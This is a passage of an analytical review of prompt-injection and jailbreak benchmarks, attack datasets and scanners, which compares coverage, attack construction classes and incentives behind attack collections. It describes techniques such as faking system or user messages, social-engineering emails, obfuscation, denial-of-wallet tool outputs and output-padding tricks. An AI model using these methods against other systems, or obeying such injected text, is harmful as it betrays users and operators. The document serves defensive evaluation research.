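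Iyer and colleagues also describe the benchmarks inconsistently. They say that the three main benchmarks share no cells, but also that all three converge on the same narrow slice of the attack surface. Neither claim fits their own mapping, in which InjecAgent and AgentDojo cover exactly the same two cells and HarmBench shares none with them. The six benchmarks are better described as two clusters, with four for jailbreaks and two for injections through tools. Tool hijacking is the fastest-growing category, and 45 of its 68 leaves are in a cell that both benchmarks in the second cluster test, which weakens the paper's suggestion that no benchmark covers the growing categories.

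Some of the gaps may only reflect the benchmarks' age. All six benchmarks date from 2023 or 2024, but 72% of the papers in which Iyer and colleagues found attacks appeared in 2025 or 2026. AgentDojo has since grown from the 629 test cases counted in the audit to over 900, according to *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026). These cases still pair an ordinary user task with a malicious injected one, so the additions fall in cells the benchmark already covered.

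### The service disruption row is no longer empty

In 2024, AgentDojo measured how often an agent still completed its user's task while under attack, which Debenedetti and colleagues described as a form of robustness to denial of service. GPT-4o completed 69% of tasks normally and 50% under attack. AgentDojo also tested five injections meant only to make the agent stop working, such as a demand that it solve a CAPTCHA. None was clearly better at disrupting the agent than the ordinary hijacking attack. Iyer and colleagues list five measurements that a service disruption benchmark needs and say that none of the six benchmarks records any of them, but AgentDojo's task completion rate comes very close to one of the five, whether answers are still correct.

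*BenchOverflow* (Feiglin, Hutnik and Lapid, 2026), a benchmark that the audit itself cites, is a more direct counterexample. It tested nine models with nine ways of asking for far too much text, such as requesting 1,200 trivia questions in one response. Each model received 100 prompts of each type four times, with responses capped at 5,000 tokens, and the study recorded how many responses passed 1,000, 3,000 and 5,000 tokens. All nine models wrote much more than they did for ordinary prompts. Adding a reminder to be concise helped, but it also cut Gemini 2.5 Flash's share of full answers to ordinary questions from 93% to 55%.

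Iyer and colleagues list BenchOverflow as evidence of an attack in the instructional cell of the service disruption row, but they describe that cell as having no standardized evaluation. Yet BenchOverflow has a public dataset, a fixed protocol and a measurement of resource use. It matches only one of the cell's 13 leaves and does not cover agents, but under the audit's rules a benchmark can get credit for a cell without testing every leaf.

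Newer work tests agents. When an agent calls a tool, the software often keeps the result and sends it back to the model with every later call, and the model's provider charges for it each time. If an attacker makes a tool return 1,000 extra tokens on each of 20 calls, the user pays for 190,000 extra input tokens (1,000 × 20 × 19 / 2). *Persistent Billable State* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) introduces DoW-Bench, a test harness for such "denial-of-wallet" attacks, and reports results for six model families. The most expensive attacked session cost $3.40 at list prices, while no harmless session cost more than $0.025. These attacks belong in the indirect injection cell because the attacker works through data that a tool returns.

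*SkillBloat* (2026) describes a related test in which the attacker controls a skill document, a file of instructions that a user installs to extend a coding agent. The attack raised the cost of one very simple task from $0.21 to $5.41. *Bounded Autonomy* (2026) evaluates a defense against three similar attacks. Against one of them, the defense cut token use from about 221,000 to 189,000.

These studies don't yet share a standard. BenchOverflow counts output tokens, DoW-Bench compares a session's total input with that of its first call, and SkillBloat reports the growth in total tokens, so a developer can't compare their results. *Clawdrain* (2026), another study of attacks that run up an agent's costs, adds that evaluations rarely separate resource use from whether the agent finished its task correctly. Defenses also seem uncommon. Zhang and colleagues read the code of 95 randomly chosen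 public projects that connect models to tools and found a working safeguard against runaway use in only 17, just one of which limited cost.

At least one gap in another row also has a test. *StepGuard* (2026) describes AgentHarm as giving agents openly malicious multi-step tasks, such as committing fraud, and checking whether they refuse or carry them out. This is tool hijacking under the rule about writing and acting, and the audit classes plain harmful requests as instructional, so AgentHarm would fill the instructional cell of the tool hijacking row.

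Adding these three cells raises coverage from six of 24 cells (25%) to nine (38%), and leaf-weighted coverage from 81% to 86%. The audit's 25% is therefore best read as describing six older benchmarks.

Attacks on model internals are harder to test because many of them need access to the model's weights, which a benchmark made of prompts can't provide. Researchers have still compared some of them with ordinary jailbreaks. Iyer and colleagues cite one that interferes with the model's output probabilities and succeeded more often than GCG on the same AdvBench requests. AdvBench is basically a list of 520 harmful behaviors, and the audit places it under obfuscation because it is paired with GCG. But anyone can run a different attack on the same list, so a benchmark's requests can help test techniques other than the ones that came with it.

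### Balance across topics is a separate question

Some reviews of safety data classify datasets by subject or purpose instead of by attack. The picture they give is much less dominated by jailbreaks. Röttger, Pernisi and colleagues, in *SafetyPrompts*, reviewed 144 open text datasets published between June 2018 and December 2024:

| Purpose | Datasets |
|---|---|
| Broad safety | 53 |
| Social bias | 33 |
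| One specific safety issue | 25 |
| Alignment with human values | 23 |
| Other | 10 |

They counted only 13 datasets designed to get unsafe answers out of models trained to respond safely, all from August 2023 or later. Jailbreaks dominate research on attacks but not safety data as a whole, so this count is consistent with the 84% from Iyer and colleagues, who started from a database of attacks and would not have counted a dataset about gender bias.

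Developers' published tests also looked different from the attack literature, at least in mid-2024. Röttger and colleagues examined 29 releases of leading models and found that 13 reported results on at least one open safety dataset. The most common were TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods, and BBQ, which tests for social bias.

*RedBench* combines 37 datasets into one collection of 29,362 prompts and sorts them into 22 risk categories and 19 domains. It needs a shared scheme because the original datasets categorize risks inconsistently. De Sá, de Senna and colleagues point out in *UnifiedBench* that even AdvBench, HarmBench and JailbreakBench use incompatible categories. Anyone comparing their balance of topics has to relabel the requests first.

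A dataset can cover topics evenly and still be very unbalanced in its attack techniques. For example, it could have 100 prompts in each of 22 risk categories, all of which ask the model to play a pirate. A dataset with one question about picking locks, written in 100 different ciphers and stories, would vary the technique but not the topic. A developer could use the first dataset to find out which subjects a model handles badly, but would learn almost nothing about how it handles ciphers.

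Sorting datasets by purpose can hide which types of attack they contain. In SafetyPrompts, Röttger and colleagues put HackAPrompt and two other prompt-hacking competitions under "other", along with datasets for moderating chats. Someone reading only the category totals would not learn that the review included any prompt injections.

A dataset that reuses old data can also be balanced across topics but not across techniques, or the reverse. Of the 59 datasets from 2024 in the review, 34 took some or all of their content from older ones, compared with 10 of 43 the year before. A common method is to sample existing prompts and add templates to them. The new dataset then gets its mix of topics from the old prompts and its mix of techniques from the templates, so an auditor has to check the two mixes separately.

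## How concentrated the collections of attack text are

Papers show which attacks researchers describe, but people who build or test a guardrail usually start from collections of attack text. The largest open collection of injections is PICorpus, which Damianakis and Psounis released in October 2026. They accepted any public injection dataset that had labels of some kind and an MIT license, which allows redistribution. Twenty datasets qualified, but a few games and competitions supply 94% of the text:

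| Source | Distinct instructions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Gandalf and Mosscap | 221,900 | 50% |
| LLMail-Inject | 148,514 | 33% |
| SaTML capture-the-flag contest | 47,682 | 11% |
| The other 16 datasets | 26,402 | 6% |

If Gandalf and Mosscap count as one source, the effective number of sources is about 2.7. The attackers' goals are just as concentrated. Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues (2025) explain in *LLMail-Inject* that Gandalf players and SaTML contestants were all trying to make a model leak a secret from its instructions. Mosscap is a version of Gandalf, so about 61% of PICorpus comes from contests with this one goal. LLMail-Inject supplies 93% of the indirect injections, and its participants all attacked the same simulated email assistant.

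PICorpus also consists largely of failed attacks, so it is more useful for studying what contestants tried than for learning which attacks work. Only 1.4% of the distinct LLMail-Inject submissions and 4.9% of the SaTML ones achieved their objective, and some Mosscap submissions are not attacks.

Damianakis and Psounis labeled 8,663 templates, about 2% of the corpus, by how the attacks are constructed. Of these, 4,663 are "curated" templates from 13 benchmarks, and the other 4,000 are a random sample from LLMail-Inject. Gandalf, Mosscap and the SaTML contest have no separable templates, so nobody knows the mix of attack constructions in the contests that supply most of the text.

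### Six parts of a text that an attacker can change

Damianakis and Psounis derived their six construction classes from how a model handles an instruction, not by sorting known attacks. They describe this handling as six decisions, each of which depends on a different part of the text. This is a simplified account of how models behave, not of their internal structure.

| Class | Part of the text | Why changing it can work | Defense aimed at it | Share of curated templates |
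|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction manipulation | The instruction itself | Training makes models follow instructions, and they separate instructions from data poorly | Training models to rank instructions by source | 99% |
| Structural spoofing | The apparent source | Models learn to trust the layout of a conversation, such as its tags | Marking or separating outside data | 35% |
| Social engineering | The reason to comply | Models learn from human text, in which people respond to pressure | Checking claims of authority outside the prompt | 29% |
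| Scenario framing | The situation | Safe behavior partly depends on the model's usual role as an assistant | Training that holds up across roles and stories | 14% |
| Output coercion | The form of the response | A model that has begun an answer tends to continue it | Filtering the output | 8% |
| Obfuscation | How legible the text is | Filters and safety training mostly cover plain text | Decoding the text before filtering it | 5% |

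The median curated template uses two classes and none uses more than five, so the shares add up to more than 100%. Of the 252 templates that use obfuscation, only 4 use no other class.

Small changes in wording can move a template from one class to another. For example, an attacker's claim to be an administrator is social engineering when written as an ordinary sentence, but structural spoofing when laid out as a system message. Marking an instruction as important is instruction manipulation, while claiming that a deadline is about to pass is social engineering.

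### What common benchmarks leave out

Developers often evaluate defenses for AI agents on AgentDojo, InjecAgent and Agent Security Bench (ASB). Open-Prompt-Injection is older and simpler, but developers who retrain models to resist attacks often reuse its attacks. The table shows what percentage of each benchmark's templates fall into each attack class.

| Benchmark | Templates | Instruction manipulation | Structural spoofing | Social engineering | Scenario framing | Output coercion | Obfuscation |
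|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 36 | 100 | 94 | 89 | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| InjecAgent | 105 | 100 | 20 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| ASB | 2,000 | 100 | 40 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Open-Prompt-Injection | 19 | 100 | 84 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

None of the four benchmarks has a template with scenario framing, so a defense could do well on all of them without ever being tested against an injection that asks the model to play a character. ASB and Open-Prompt-Injection use only two classes, and InjecAgent would too without its one template that uses output coercion. AgentDojo adds social engineering, mostly in messages that pose as the user, and obfuscation, in three templates where the arguments for a tool are written as data.

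These gaps would be less serious if developers routinely added a broader benchmark, but the broad benchmarks are small. Damianakis and Psounis found only two sources whose injections cover all six classes. One combines two versions of CyberSecEval and has 154 templates, and the other, a 2023 collection, has 20.

### How one benchmark changes the shares

ASB supplies 2,000 of the 4,663 curated templates, or 43%. These 2,000 combine 400 tool names with five wrappers. Each tool name corresponds to one request, so an auditor who separates templates from requests could reasonably count ASB as five templates.

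Two of the five wrappers use structural spoofing, and the other three use only instruction manipulation. ASB therefore lowers the apparent share of every class it lacks. Social engineering appears in about 1,375 of the 4,663 curated templates but in none of ASB's, so excluding ASB raises social engineering's share from 29% to about 52% (1,375 out of 2,663). Obfuscation rises from 5% to about 9% (252 out of 2,663).

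These figures are approximate because each benchmark's share is published as a whole percentage. ASB's 0% could represent up to nine templates, which would change a result by about a third of a percentage point. Templates that appear in several benchmarks could also cause error, but 542 of the 556 shared templates belong to the TaskTracker and SEP datasets, so the effect on ASB is tiny.

Another option is to keep every benchmark and give each one equal weight:

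| Class | All curated templates | Without ASB | Benchmarks weighted equally |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction manipulation | 99% | 99% | 99% |
| Structural spoofing | 35% | 32% | 43% |
| Social engineering | 29% | 52% | 32% |
| Scenario framing | 14% | 24% | 14% |
| Output coercion | 8% | 15% | 21% |
| Obfuscation | 5% | 9% | 9% |
| **Effective number of classes** | **3.0** | **3.7** | **3.6** |

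(The effective numbers are based on shares of labels, not of templates.)

Equal weighting, though, can give small collections too much influence. PromptInject has only five templates, but the four that use output coercion account for about 6 of the 21 percentage points in that row.

Removing ASB doesn't reveal the true mix either, because the next-largest benchmark then skews it. BrowseSafe, a set of attacks on AI browsers, has 1,079 templates. It supplies nearly two-thirds of the templates with social engineering and almost nine-tenths of those with scenario framing. With both benchmarks removed, social engineering falls back to about 31% and scenario framing drops to about 5%. Similarly, PIArena supplies roughly 280 of the 391 templates with output coercion.

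After correcting for labeling errors, Damianakis and Psounis give a 95% interval of 24.6% to 29.6% for social engineering's share. This interval reflects uncertainty about how well the labels fit these particular templates. It doesn't account for the choice of benchmarks, which can move the share by more than 20 percentage points.

ASB also makes the attacks look simpler overall. About 38% of all curated templates use only one class, which suggests a very simple injection. ASB contributes 1,200 of those templates, and without it the figure is 22%.

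In all these recalculations, nearly every injection uses instruction manipulation, which is mostly a matter of definition, and obfuscation is uncommon in curated benchmarks. The ranking of the classes in between depends on how the analyst selects and weights the benchmarks.

### Attacks on a defended email assistant

LLMail-Inject has a very different mix. Its contestants wrote emails to a simulated AI assistant, trying to make it send a message that its user had not requested. Between December 2024 and April 2025, 839 people made 461,640 submissions, which contained 208,095 distinct prompts. To succeed, an email had to reach the model, get past the defenses and make the assistant call its email tool with the right details.

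Abdelnabi and colleagues told contestants how the defenses worked and gave them feedback on which steps each attempt had passed. Failed attempts carried no penalty, so people could revise an attack as often as they liked. Each version of the task used one of five defenses:

- Spotlighting, which marks outside data so that the model can tell it apart from instructions.
- Prompt Shield, Microsoft's text classifier.
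- TaskTracker, which looks for signs in the model's internal activations that it has drifted from the user's task.
- A language model that judges whether an email contains an injection.
- All four together.

In the sample Damianakis and Psounis labeled, 76% of the templates use structural spoofing, 69% obfuscation, 67% social engineering, 12% output coercion and 4% scenario framing. Correcting for labeling errors lowers obfuscation to about 63% and social engineering to about 59%. The effective number of classes is 4.3, higher than for any version of the benchmark mix above. A contest with one target and one basic goal therefore produced a more even spread of constructions than 13 benchmarks combined.

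The sample includes only the first phase of the competition and overrepresents submissions that triggered the email tool. Each template counts separately, so a team that submitted hundreds of variations on one coded message would raise the share of obfuscation more than a team that submitted one. The dataset records which team made each submission, so an analyst could give every team equal weight.

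### Adaptation or email?

Damianakis and Psounis attribute the difference to attackers adapting to a live defense by using constructions that benchmarks neglect. The email setting could also explain part of it, and how much each factor contributes probably varies by class.

Adaptation is not needed to explain the high share of structural spoofing. Its share is 94% in AgentDojo and 84% in Open-Prompt-Injection, both of which consist of fixed attacks. An injection hidden in data has to pass for something other than data, so faking a message from the user or the system is an obvious tactic with or without a filter. The share across all benchmarks is only 35% because the five largest, which supply most of the templates, have shares between 16% and 42%.

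Social engineering is similar. Without ASB, the gap between LLMail-Inject and the benchmarks shrinks from 37 percentage points to about 15, even before the correction for labeling errors. AgentDojo's share (89%) and BrowseSafe's (82%) are both higher than LLMail-Inject's. Email also suits this approach, since people already use it to ask each other for favors. One successful submission was written as a friendly note from a stressed colleague who promised to buy pizza and beer.

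The low share of scenario framing may come from the contest's goal. Role-play is useful for persuading a model to write something it would normally refuse, but a routine email isn't forbidden content. Abdelnabi and colleagues found that attacks on GPT-4o-mini had to look like part of the assistant's ordinary task, and a fictional world would usually make that harder.

Obfuscation is the attack class most likely to reflect adaptation to defenses. It makes up no more than 30% of any curated benchmark, and the one that reaches 30% has just 20 templates. Contestants had a clear reason to disguise their text, because most of the defenses looked for suspicious emails. But the class includes rewording an instruction, translating it and burying it in irrelevant text, as well as using codes, so a share of 63% to 69% doesn't mean that most attackers used ciphers.

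The competition can't show whether filters cause people to use obfuscation, because every version of the task had a defense. The first phase had 40 versions, combining four email scenarios, two models and five defenses. A direct test would give some contestants the same task without a defense. A weaker test is possible with the existing data, which record the defense, team and time of every submission. If filters do cause obfuscation, it should become more common as a team revises its attacks, and it should be more common against Prompt Shield than against Spotlighting, which marks the text without trying to detect an attack. Damianakis and Psounis pooled all the defenses, so their figures can't show whether either is true.

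Some evidence also suggests that the attacks are not specific to email. When Abdelnabi and colleagues adapted them to other settings, the attacks succeeded 37% of the time on simple coding tasks and 28% to 45% of the time on file management. However, attackers starting from scratch in those settings might prefer other constructions.

### Many wordings, few mechanisms

Abdelnabi and colleagues argue that no single attack strategy makes up much of LLMail-Inject. They converted each prompt into numbers based on its words, then used the k-means algorithm to sort the prompts into 500 clusters. The 20 largest clusters contained between 1,000 and 3,000 prompts each, so the largest had about 1.4% of the dataset. A second algorithm, HDBSCAN, found 198 clusters and left 92,615 prompts (45%) unclustered because they were too unlike the rest.

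This doesn't necessarily contradict the finding that structural spoofing, obfuscation and social engineering each appear in most of the templates, because the two analyses measure different things. K-means needs the number of clusters in advance, and with 500 clusters the average one has only about 416 prompts. It also groups texts by vocabulary, so two emails that both fake a message from the user will probably land in different clusters if one is about a budget and the other about a birthday party.

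Damianakis and Psounis showed how strongly wording can affect clusters. They sorted the curated templates into ten clusters, using a text-encoding model instructed to focus on rhetorical strategy instead of topic. Pairs of templates from different benchmarks that used exactly the same techniques still shared a cluster only 0.3% of the time, compared with 15% for random pairs.

The LLMail-Inject clusters are therefore good evidence that contestants wrote varied text, which matters for a detector that might memorize phrases, but weak evidence that they used many different mechanisms. Abdelnabi and colleagues also had GPT-5.4 extract strategies from successful attacks in the second phase, when a blocklist stopped people from resubmitting close variants of earlier attacks. It produced 12 families, far fewer than 500.

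### Other widely used datasets

Many developers download datasets from Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, without knowing much about what is in them. HiddenLayer's *Evaluating Prompt Injection Datasets* (2025) reviews several popular ones. HiddenLayer is a security vendor that develops its own injection detector, and its ratings are professional opinion, not based on a systematic count.

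| Dataset | Rows | Labels | Attack mix | HiddenLayer's rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| deepset | 662 | 37% malicious | Mostly attempts to get politically biased text | Use with caution |
| jayavibhav (injection) | 327,000 | 50% injections | A limited range of techniques | Use with caution |
| jayavibhav (safety) | 60,000 | Harmless, injection or harmful request | Injections and plain harmful requests | Recommended |
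| Qualifire | 5,000 | 40% attacks, with little apparent labeling error | Injections and role-play jailbreaks | Recommended |
| Mosscap | 280,000 | None | Attempts to extract a secret, often repeated | Not recommended |

A collection's size is a poor guide to its variety. The deepset collection has only about 245 malicious prompts, most of which have the same kind of goal. The jayavibhav dataset has about 500 times as many rows, but HiddenLayer suggests that a sample of 10,000 from each class is enough for most purposes. PICorpus supports the complaint about repetition in Mosscap. It has 221,900 distinct instructions from Gandalf and Mosscap combined, so at least a fifth of Mosscap's 280,000 rows are probably exact copies.

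The labels can be misleading too. HiddenLayer notes that dataset makers often mix injections with requests that use no attack technique and simply ask for toxic or politically biased text. A guardrail may flag these requests because they violate a content policy, so flagging them is weak evidence that it can recognize an attack.

HiddenLayer objects to the competition datasets partly because their goals are narrow, but that objection is less convincing for someone studying how attacks are constructed. Damianakis and Psounis point out that Gandalf's own categories cover five of the six construction classes, even though every player had the same goal. A dataset with one goal can still be a useful source of constructions if someone cleans and labels it.

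HiddenLayer also checked its ratings by sending samples from four datasets to three models and counting refusals. The models refused prompts from HackAPrompt, another competition dataset, less often than malicious prompts from the datasets HiddenLayer had rated more highly. HiddenLayer took this as support for its view that the HackAPrompt attacks are weak. But many of those attacks only try to make the model print a harmless phrase, which gives it little reason to refuse. As HiddenLayer says, the most dangerous attacks don't trigger refusals either, because the model complies.

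### JailbreakDB

PICorpus leaves out dedicated jailbreak benchmarks, but JailbreakDB covers them on a similar scale. It contains 445,752 prompts labeled as jailbreaks, from 48 sources, and 1,094,122 harmless prompts from 14 sources. Hong and colleagues assembled it from the datasets they found while reviewing 272 papers.

The jailbreak label is broader than the usual definition. It covers harmful requests made plainly, such as a direct question about making a weapon, as well as those that use a technique like role-play or encoding. A separate column marks whether a prompt uses any technique, so users can separate the two groups. The figure of 445,752 attacks therefore includes prompts that make no attempt to get around a safeguard.

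That column has only two values, yes and no, so it can't show how common role-play or encoding is. The source column helps a little, but an entry might be a dataset, a collection of datasets or the method that generated the attack. The mix of techniques in JailbreakDB's large set of jailbreaks is therefore unknown, and an auditor would need to label a sample before claiming that any family dominates it.

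Hong and colleagues recommend that people testing defenses sample as evenly as possible across the sources, report the result for each source, and average those results without weighting them by source size. This prevents one huge source from dominating the score, but it doesn't balance the attack families. If 30 of the 48 sources consisted mostly of role-play, an even sample across sources would still be mostly role-play.

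### Most of the text is in English

Damianakis and Psounis say that English is overrepresented in PICorpus but don't give a figure. In *Safety of Large Language Models Beyond English*, Krasnodębska, Dziewulska and colleagues (2026) report that 78.5% of the safety datasets in Röttger and colleagues' review are only in English. Those datasets include ones on toxicity and social bias, so the share for attack collections could be higher or lower.

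The other languages are also unevenly represented. Krasnodębska and colleagues reviewed 43 papers on safety in languages other than English and found 111 languages in the datasets. Chinese appeared in 22 datasets, French in 19 and Italian in 18, while Burmese, Nyanja and Tagalog appeared in one each. About 90% of the datasets included at least one language with abundant digital resources, but fewer than 8% included a language with almost none.

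Adding languages to a dataset does not necessarily add new attack techniques. Only 30% of the datasets that Krasnodębska and colleagues reviewed explicitly included adversarial examples, such as jailbreaks. Many of the studies used automatic translations of existing benchmarks, which generally keep the original techniques. For example, translating ASB into ten languages would produce 20,000 new templates with the same five wrappers.

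The imbalance can affect how an auditor classifies an attack. PIAtlas counts translating an instruction into another language as obfuscation because many filters mostly cover English. That makes sense for a line of Polish inserted into an English email. But when a Polish user writes to a Polish company's chatbot, Polish is the ordinary language to use, and a sudden switch to English would be the obfuscation.

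## Why some attack families accumulate

An attack family can accumulate in public datasets because it is easy to test, popular tools include it, or people keep copying the same few sources. It can also accumulate because attackers really use it. These causes leave different traces in the data, so an auditor can often rule some out.

### Attacks that are easy to score

People can collect an attack in bulk if software can check whether it worked. The clearest case is HackAPrompt, a contest held in May and June 2023 and described in *Ignore This Title and HackAPrompt* (Schulhoff, Pinto et al., 2023). More than 2,800 people tried to override the instructions of three models. Each of the ten challenges gave the model an ordinary task, such as translating a sentence into Spanish, and contestants had to make it print "I have been PWNED" or reveal a hidden key instead. The organizers chose these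 goals because the output would harm nobody and software could check it.

Contestants submitted 560,161 prompts in a practice area, where 7.7% succeeded, and 41,596 to the leaderboard, where 83% succeeded. A leaderboard entry could contain answers to up to ten challenges, so someone who improved one answer would usually resubmit the others with it. The leaderboard data therefore probably contains many copies of the same successful prompts.

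The scoring rules also shaped the attacks. An attack succeeded only if the model output the exact phrase and nothing else, but ChatGPT tended to add words after it. One team solved this by padding its prompt with thousands of tokens, which left the model room for only about five tokens of output. Someone stealing a customer list would rarely need this trick, because extra text after the list would rarely matter. Longer prompts scored lower, but a win against ChatGPT counted double. In the paper's worked example, a 4,000-token attack on ChatGPT would earn 2 × (10,000 − 4,000) = 12,000 points per unit of difficulty, while a 50-token attack on GPT-3 would earn 9,950. The paper's general formula uses 100,000 instead of 10,000, which makes the length penalty proportionally even smaller.

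Input filters also influenced which attacks accumulated. Most practice attempts went to four challenges, two of which banned certain words or letters. One of those two also put a backslash before every character, and contestants got around this by writing in Chinese, which packs more meaning into each character. Someone who found these prompts without knowing the rules might conclude that attackers generally prefer Chinese.

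Schulhoff and colleagues identified 29 techniques and had GPT-4 classify 1,000 of the prompts. Almost every prompt contained a simple instruction or a combination of instructions. The paper's text lists attacks that tell the model to ignore its other instructions as the next most common technique, but a figure caption lists attacks that continue the application's own prompt. GPT-4 agreed with the researchers' labels only about 75% of the time, so neither ranking is safe to rely on.

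The contest did not directly test three of the six attacker goals that Schulhoff and colleagues list: recovering training data, wasting the operator's tokens, and denying service to other users. These goals are harder to check. Iyer and colleagues argue that a benchmark for service disruption would have to record the tokens, time and cost of each request, and state the attacker's budget and the defender's capacity. Many attacks on model internals also need access to the model's weights or activations, whereas checking for a fixed phrase needs only the output.

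Difficulty of measurement can't be the whole explanation, though. Software can count output tokens as easily as it can match a phrase, and BenchOverflow counted them for nine models. Latency and cost are harder to compare because they depend on hardware and prices.

Easy scoring also seems to narrow the range of attack goals in a dataset more than the range of constructions. LLMail-Inject had one basic goal but a more even spread of constructions than 13 benchmarks combined. An auditor who suspects that easy scoring has skewed a dataset should count its distinct target outputs. If thousands of attacks target the same string, and goals with no simple check are missing, the scoring method probably explains part of the imbalance.

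### What the tools include

Once someone publishes working code for an attack, other researchers can run it without inventing anything. GCG appears in 376 (44%) of the 863 papers in which Iyer and colleagues found attacks. AutoDAN, another automated way of producing jailbreaks, appears in 259 (30%). The count doesn't separate papers that ran these methods from papers that only discussed them.

GCG has 29 names and AutoDAN has 11, so counting by name would split one dominant attack into many smaller ones. The extra names don't make either method more common.

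Iyer and colleagues also report that only 11% of mentions of attack-generation methods are novel, and conclude that researchers have moved from discovery to refinement. But this novelty rate is also based on mentions, so repeated mentions of a few famous methods lower it. Of the 492 distinct methods, 270 (55%) are novel, compared with 47% of distinct jailbreaks, so researchers are still inventing methods even though they keep returning to the same few.

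GCG spread even though it takes a lot of computation to run. *StruQ* (Chen, Piet and colleagues, 2024) tested it against a defense that trains a model to ignore instructions in outside data. GCG queried the model about 256,000 times for each attack, while TAP, in which one language model writes and revises attacks on another, needed about 100 queries. Both took more than 100 times as many GPU hours as the handwritten attacks. However, both already existed as jailbreaking tools, and the researchers could adapt them to prompt injection with modest changes. For instance, they replaced the model that TAP uses to judge success with a search for the target word.

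GCG was also a good choice because it succeeded 97% of the time against an undefended Llama model. A defense tested only on weaker attacks would have looked better than it was. A method can become a standard comparison because it is strong, then remain one because researchers need to compare their results with earlier papers.

Scanners make reuse easier still. garak, an open-source scanner, sends a model batches of known attacks called probes, and by default it runs all the active ones. NVIDIA's *Create an Auditor Configuration* lists the garak probes that the company's testing service runs by default, which make about 79,070 requests. They include:

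- 15 probes that each use a different encoding
- nine that hide instructions in text such as reports and résumés
- three related to DAN ("do anything now"), a famous role-play jailbreak
- saved prompts from GCG and TAP

One of the three DAN probes uses saved prompts from AutoDAN. Saved prompts let the user skip the search, but they aren't fitted to the model under test, so they are a weaker test than a fresh attack. Some probes also send many more prompts than others, so the number of probes is a poor guide to the number of prompts.

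Scanner maintainers can also limit an attack family that has accumulated many probes. NVIDIA leaves 16 of the DAN group's 19 probes off by default, including all seven numbered versions of the original prompt.

Promptfoo, another open-source scanner, by default generates five tests in English for each selected type of risk, then sends each test both plainly and through two jailbreak strategies, according to its *Red team Configuration*. Promptfoo's *Red Team Strategies* lists Base64 encoding as a separate option and recommends two jailbreak strategies for most applications, one for single messages and one for conversations. Default scans of the same chatbot with the two tools would therefore test very different mixes of attacks.

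These defaults could reach many people. OpenAI's guide *Red teaming* directs developers to Promptfoo, which also maintains the database that Iyer and colleagues used. But no study appears to have linked any scanner's defaults to the attacks that people later report, so this cause is plausible but undocumented. Comparing reports from before and after a change in the defaults would test it. In a single corpus, signs of a scanner's influence are category names that match its probe list, the same small number of tests in every category, and identical prompts in reports from unrelated organizations.

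### Reused datasets and attack lists

Copying can make an attack family common without anyone intending it. Besides the repackaged HackAPrompt data, HiddenLayer lists a dataset of 535,000 rows that merges several existing injection datasets. Developers who download such datasets may not realize where the attacks came from. HiddenLayer also warns that focusing on HackAPrompt means building a "PWNED detector", and says many datasets contain too many weak versions of DAN.

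A tool can describe attacks differently from the benchmark that supplied them. Promptfoo can generate tests from HarmBench, a jailbreak benchmark, but Promptfoo's documentation describes these tests as covering prompt injection. Counting attacks by their descriptions would therefore overstate the number of injections.

Defenses also reuse existing attacks. Damianakis and Psounis name StruQ among the defenses that reuse attack types from Open-Prompt-Injection. About half of StruQ's training examples contain no attack, and the rest use two types. One type adds a plain instruction to the data, and the other adds a fake answer to the user's task, followed by a new instruction.

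In *SecAlign*, Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2024) train StruQ's successor on the same two attack types and test it with ten sentences written for StruQ. They later used an improved version to build a 70-billion-parameter model. Sizhe Chen and David Wagner worked on both papers, but *StruQ* calls the plain attack "Naive" and *SecAlign* calls it "Straightforward", so a name search would miss the connection.

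Reused data can also be less varied than its source. The StruQ tests use 20 of HackAPrompt's roughly 600,000 prompts, and all 20 are successful attacks on the first challenge. That challenge had no input filter, so the sample leaves out the tricks that contestants invented to beat filters.

Test results, as well as habit, help explain StruQ's choice of training attacks. Chen, Piet and colleagues compared four ways of adding attacks to the training data, and several combinations. The pair they chose cut the success rate of the strongest attack in that comparison from 41% to 0%, with little loss in the quality of ordinary answers. Another pair also reached 0% but reduced quality slightly more. These results support the choice among those options, but the options and the six test attacks all came from familiar types, so the comparison could not show whether an unfamiliar type would have been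 more useful.

An auditor can detect reuse by tracing each text to its earliest known source. If a family's share falls sharply when each text is counted only once, copying between datasets explains much of that share. If the share doesn't fall, paraphrased copies may still account for it, so the auditor should check for them before ruling out reuse. To find repetition within a single benchmark, such as ASB's 400 tool names in five wrappers, the auditor needs to separate templates from requests instead.

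### Publicity and prizes

Prizes can steer what people attack, and the HackAPrompt competition provides unusually clear evidence of this. The organizers expected GPT-3, the default model in the practice area, to be the most popular target. It received only 10% of the attempts, compared with 49% for ChatGPT and 41% for FlanT5-XXL. Schulhoff and colleagues attribute this to the double score for ChatGPT and a separate $2,000 prize for the best entry using FlanT5-XXL.

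The prize may not fully explain the second case. Contestants could use FlanT5-XXL for free but needed their own OpenAI account for the other two models, and some found FlanT5-XXL easier to attack on the early challenges. These figures also cover only which models contestants targeted. The evidence that incentives favored a technique comes from the padding attack, which raised leaderboard scores considerably because wins against ChatGPT counted double.

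Bug bounties, which pay people to report security flaws, could have the same effect. A program that paid only for jailbreaks would mostly collect jailbreaks. Showing that this has skewed the public data would require comparing programs with different payment rules, and no one seems to have done that.

Test designers' use of viral jailbreaks is better documented. garak has probes based on DAN and on the "grandma" trick, in which a user asks the model to play a grandmother. Promptfoo has a set of tests based on a popular GitHub collection of jailbreaks. The instructions for one HackAPrompt challenge used material from a jailbreak-sharing website. It is unknown how much this adds to a family's share, and designers might have found the same attacks without the publicity.

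The influence of risk rankings is less clear. The StruQ and SecAlign papers both mention near the beginning that OWASP ranks prompt injection first. The researchers evidently considered the ranking a good argument for their work, but they might have studied prompt injection even if OWASP had ranked it fifth.

The dates of entries are the most useful evidence of whether publicity caused a family's growth. If it did, entries should increase after a jailbreak goes viral or a contest announces its prizes, and many should resemble the publicized wording. If the growth began earlier, something else must have started it. An increase that follows publicity could still have another cause, such as the release of a new model, so it is worth comparing the family with others that received no publicity.

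### Attacks that stay private

Some families may look rare because the people who know about them don't publish them. HiddenLayer says it avoids publishing truly dangerous data so as not to help attackers. Similarly, most public records from 0DIN, a Mozilla program that collects reports of AI vulnerabilities, give only general information, such as the affected model and the type of vulnerability (Thal, 2026, *Public Disclosures Corpus on Hugging Face and Mozilla Data Collective*). 0DIN releases the prompts only for a small group of records that reviewers have approved.

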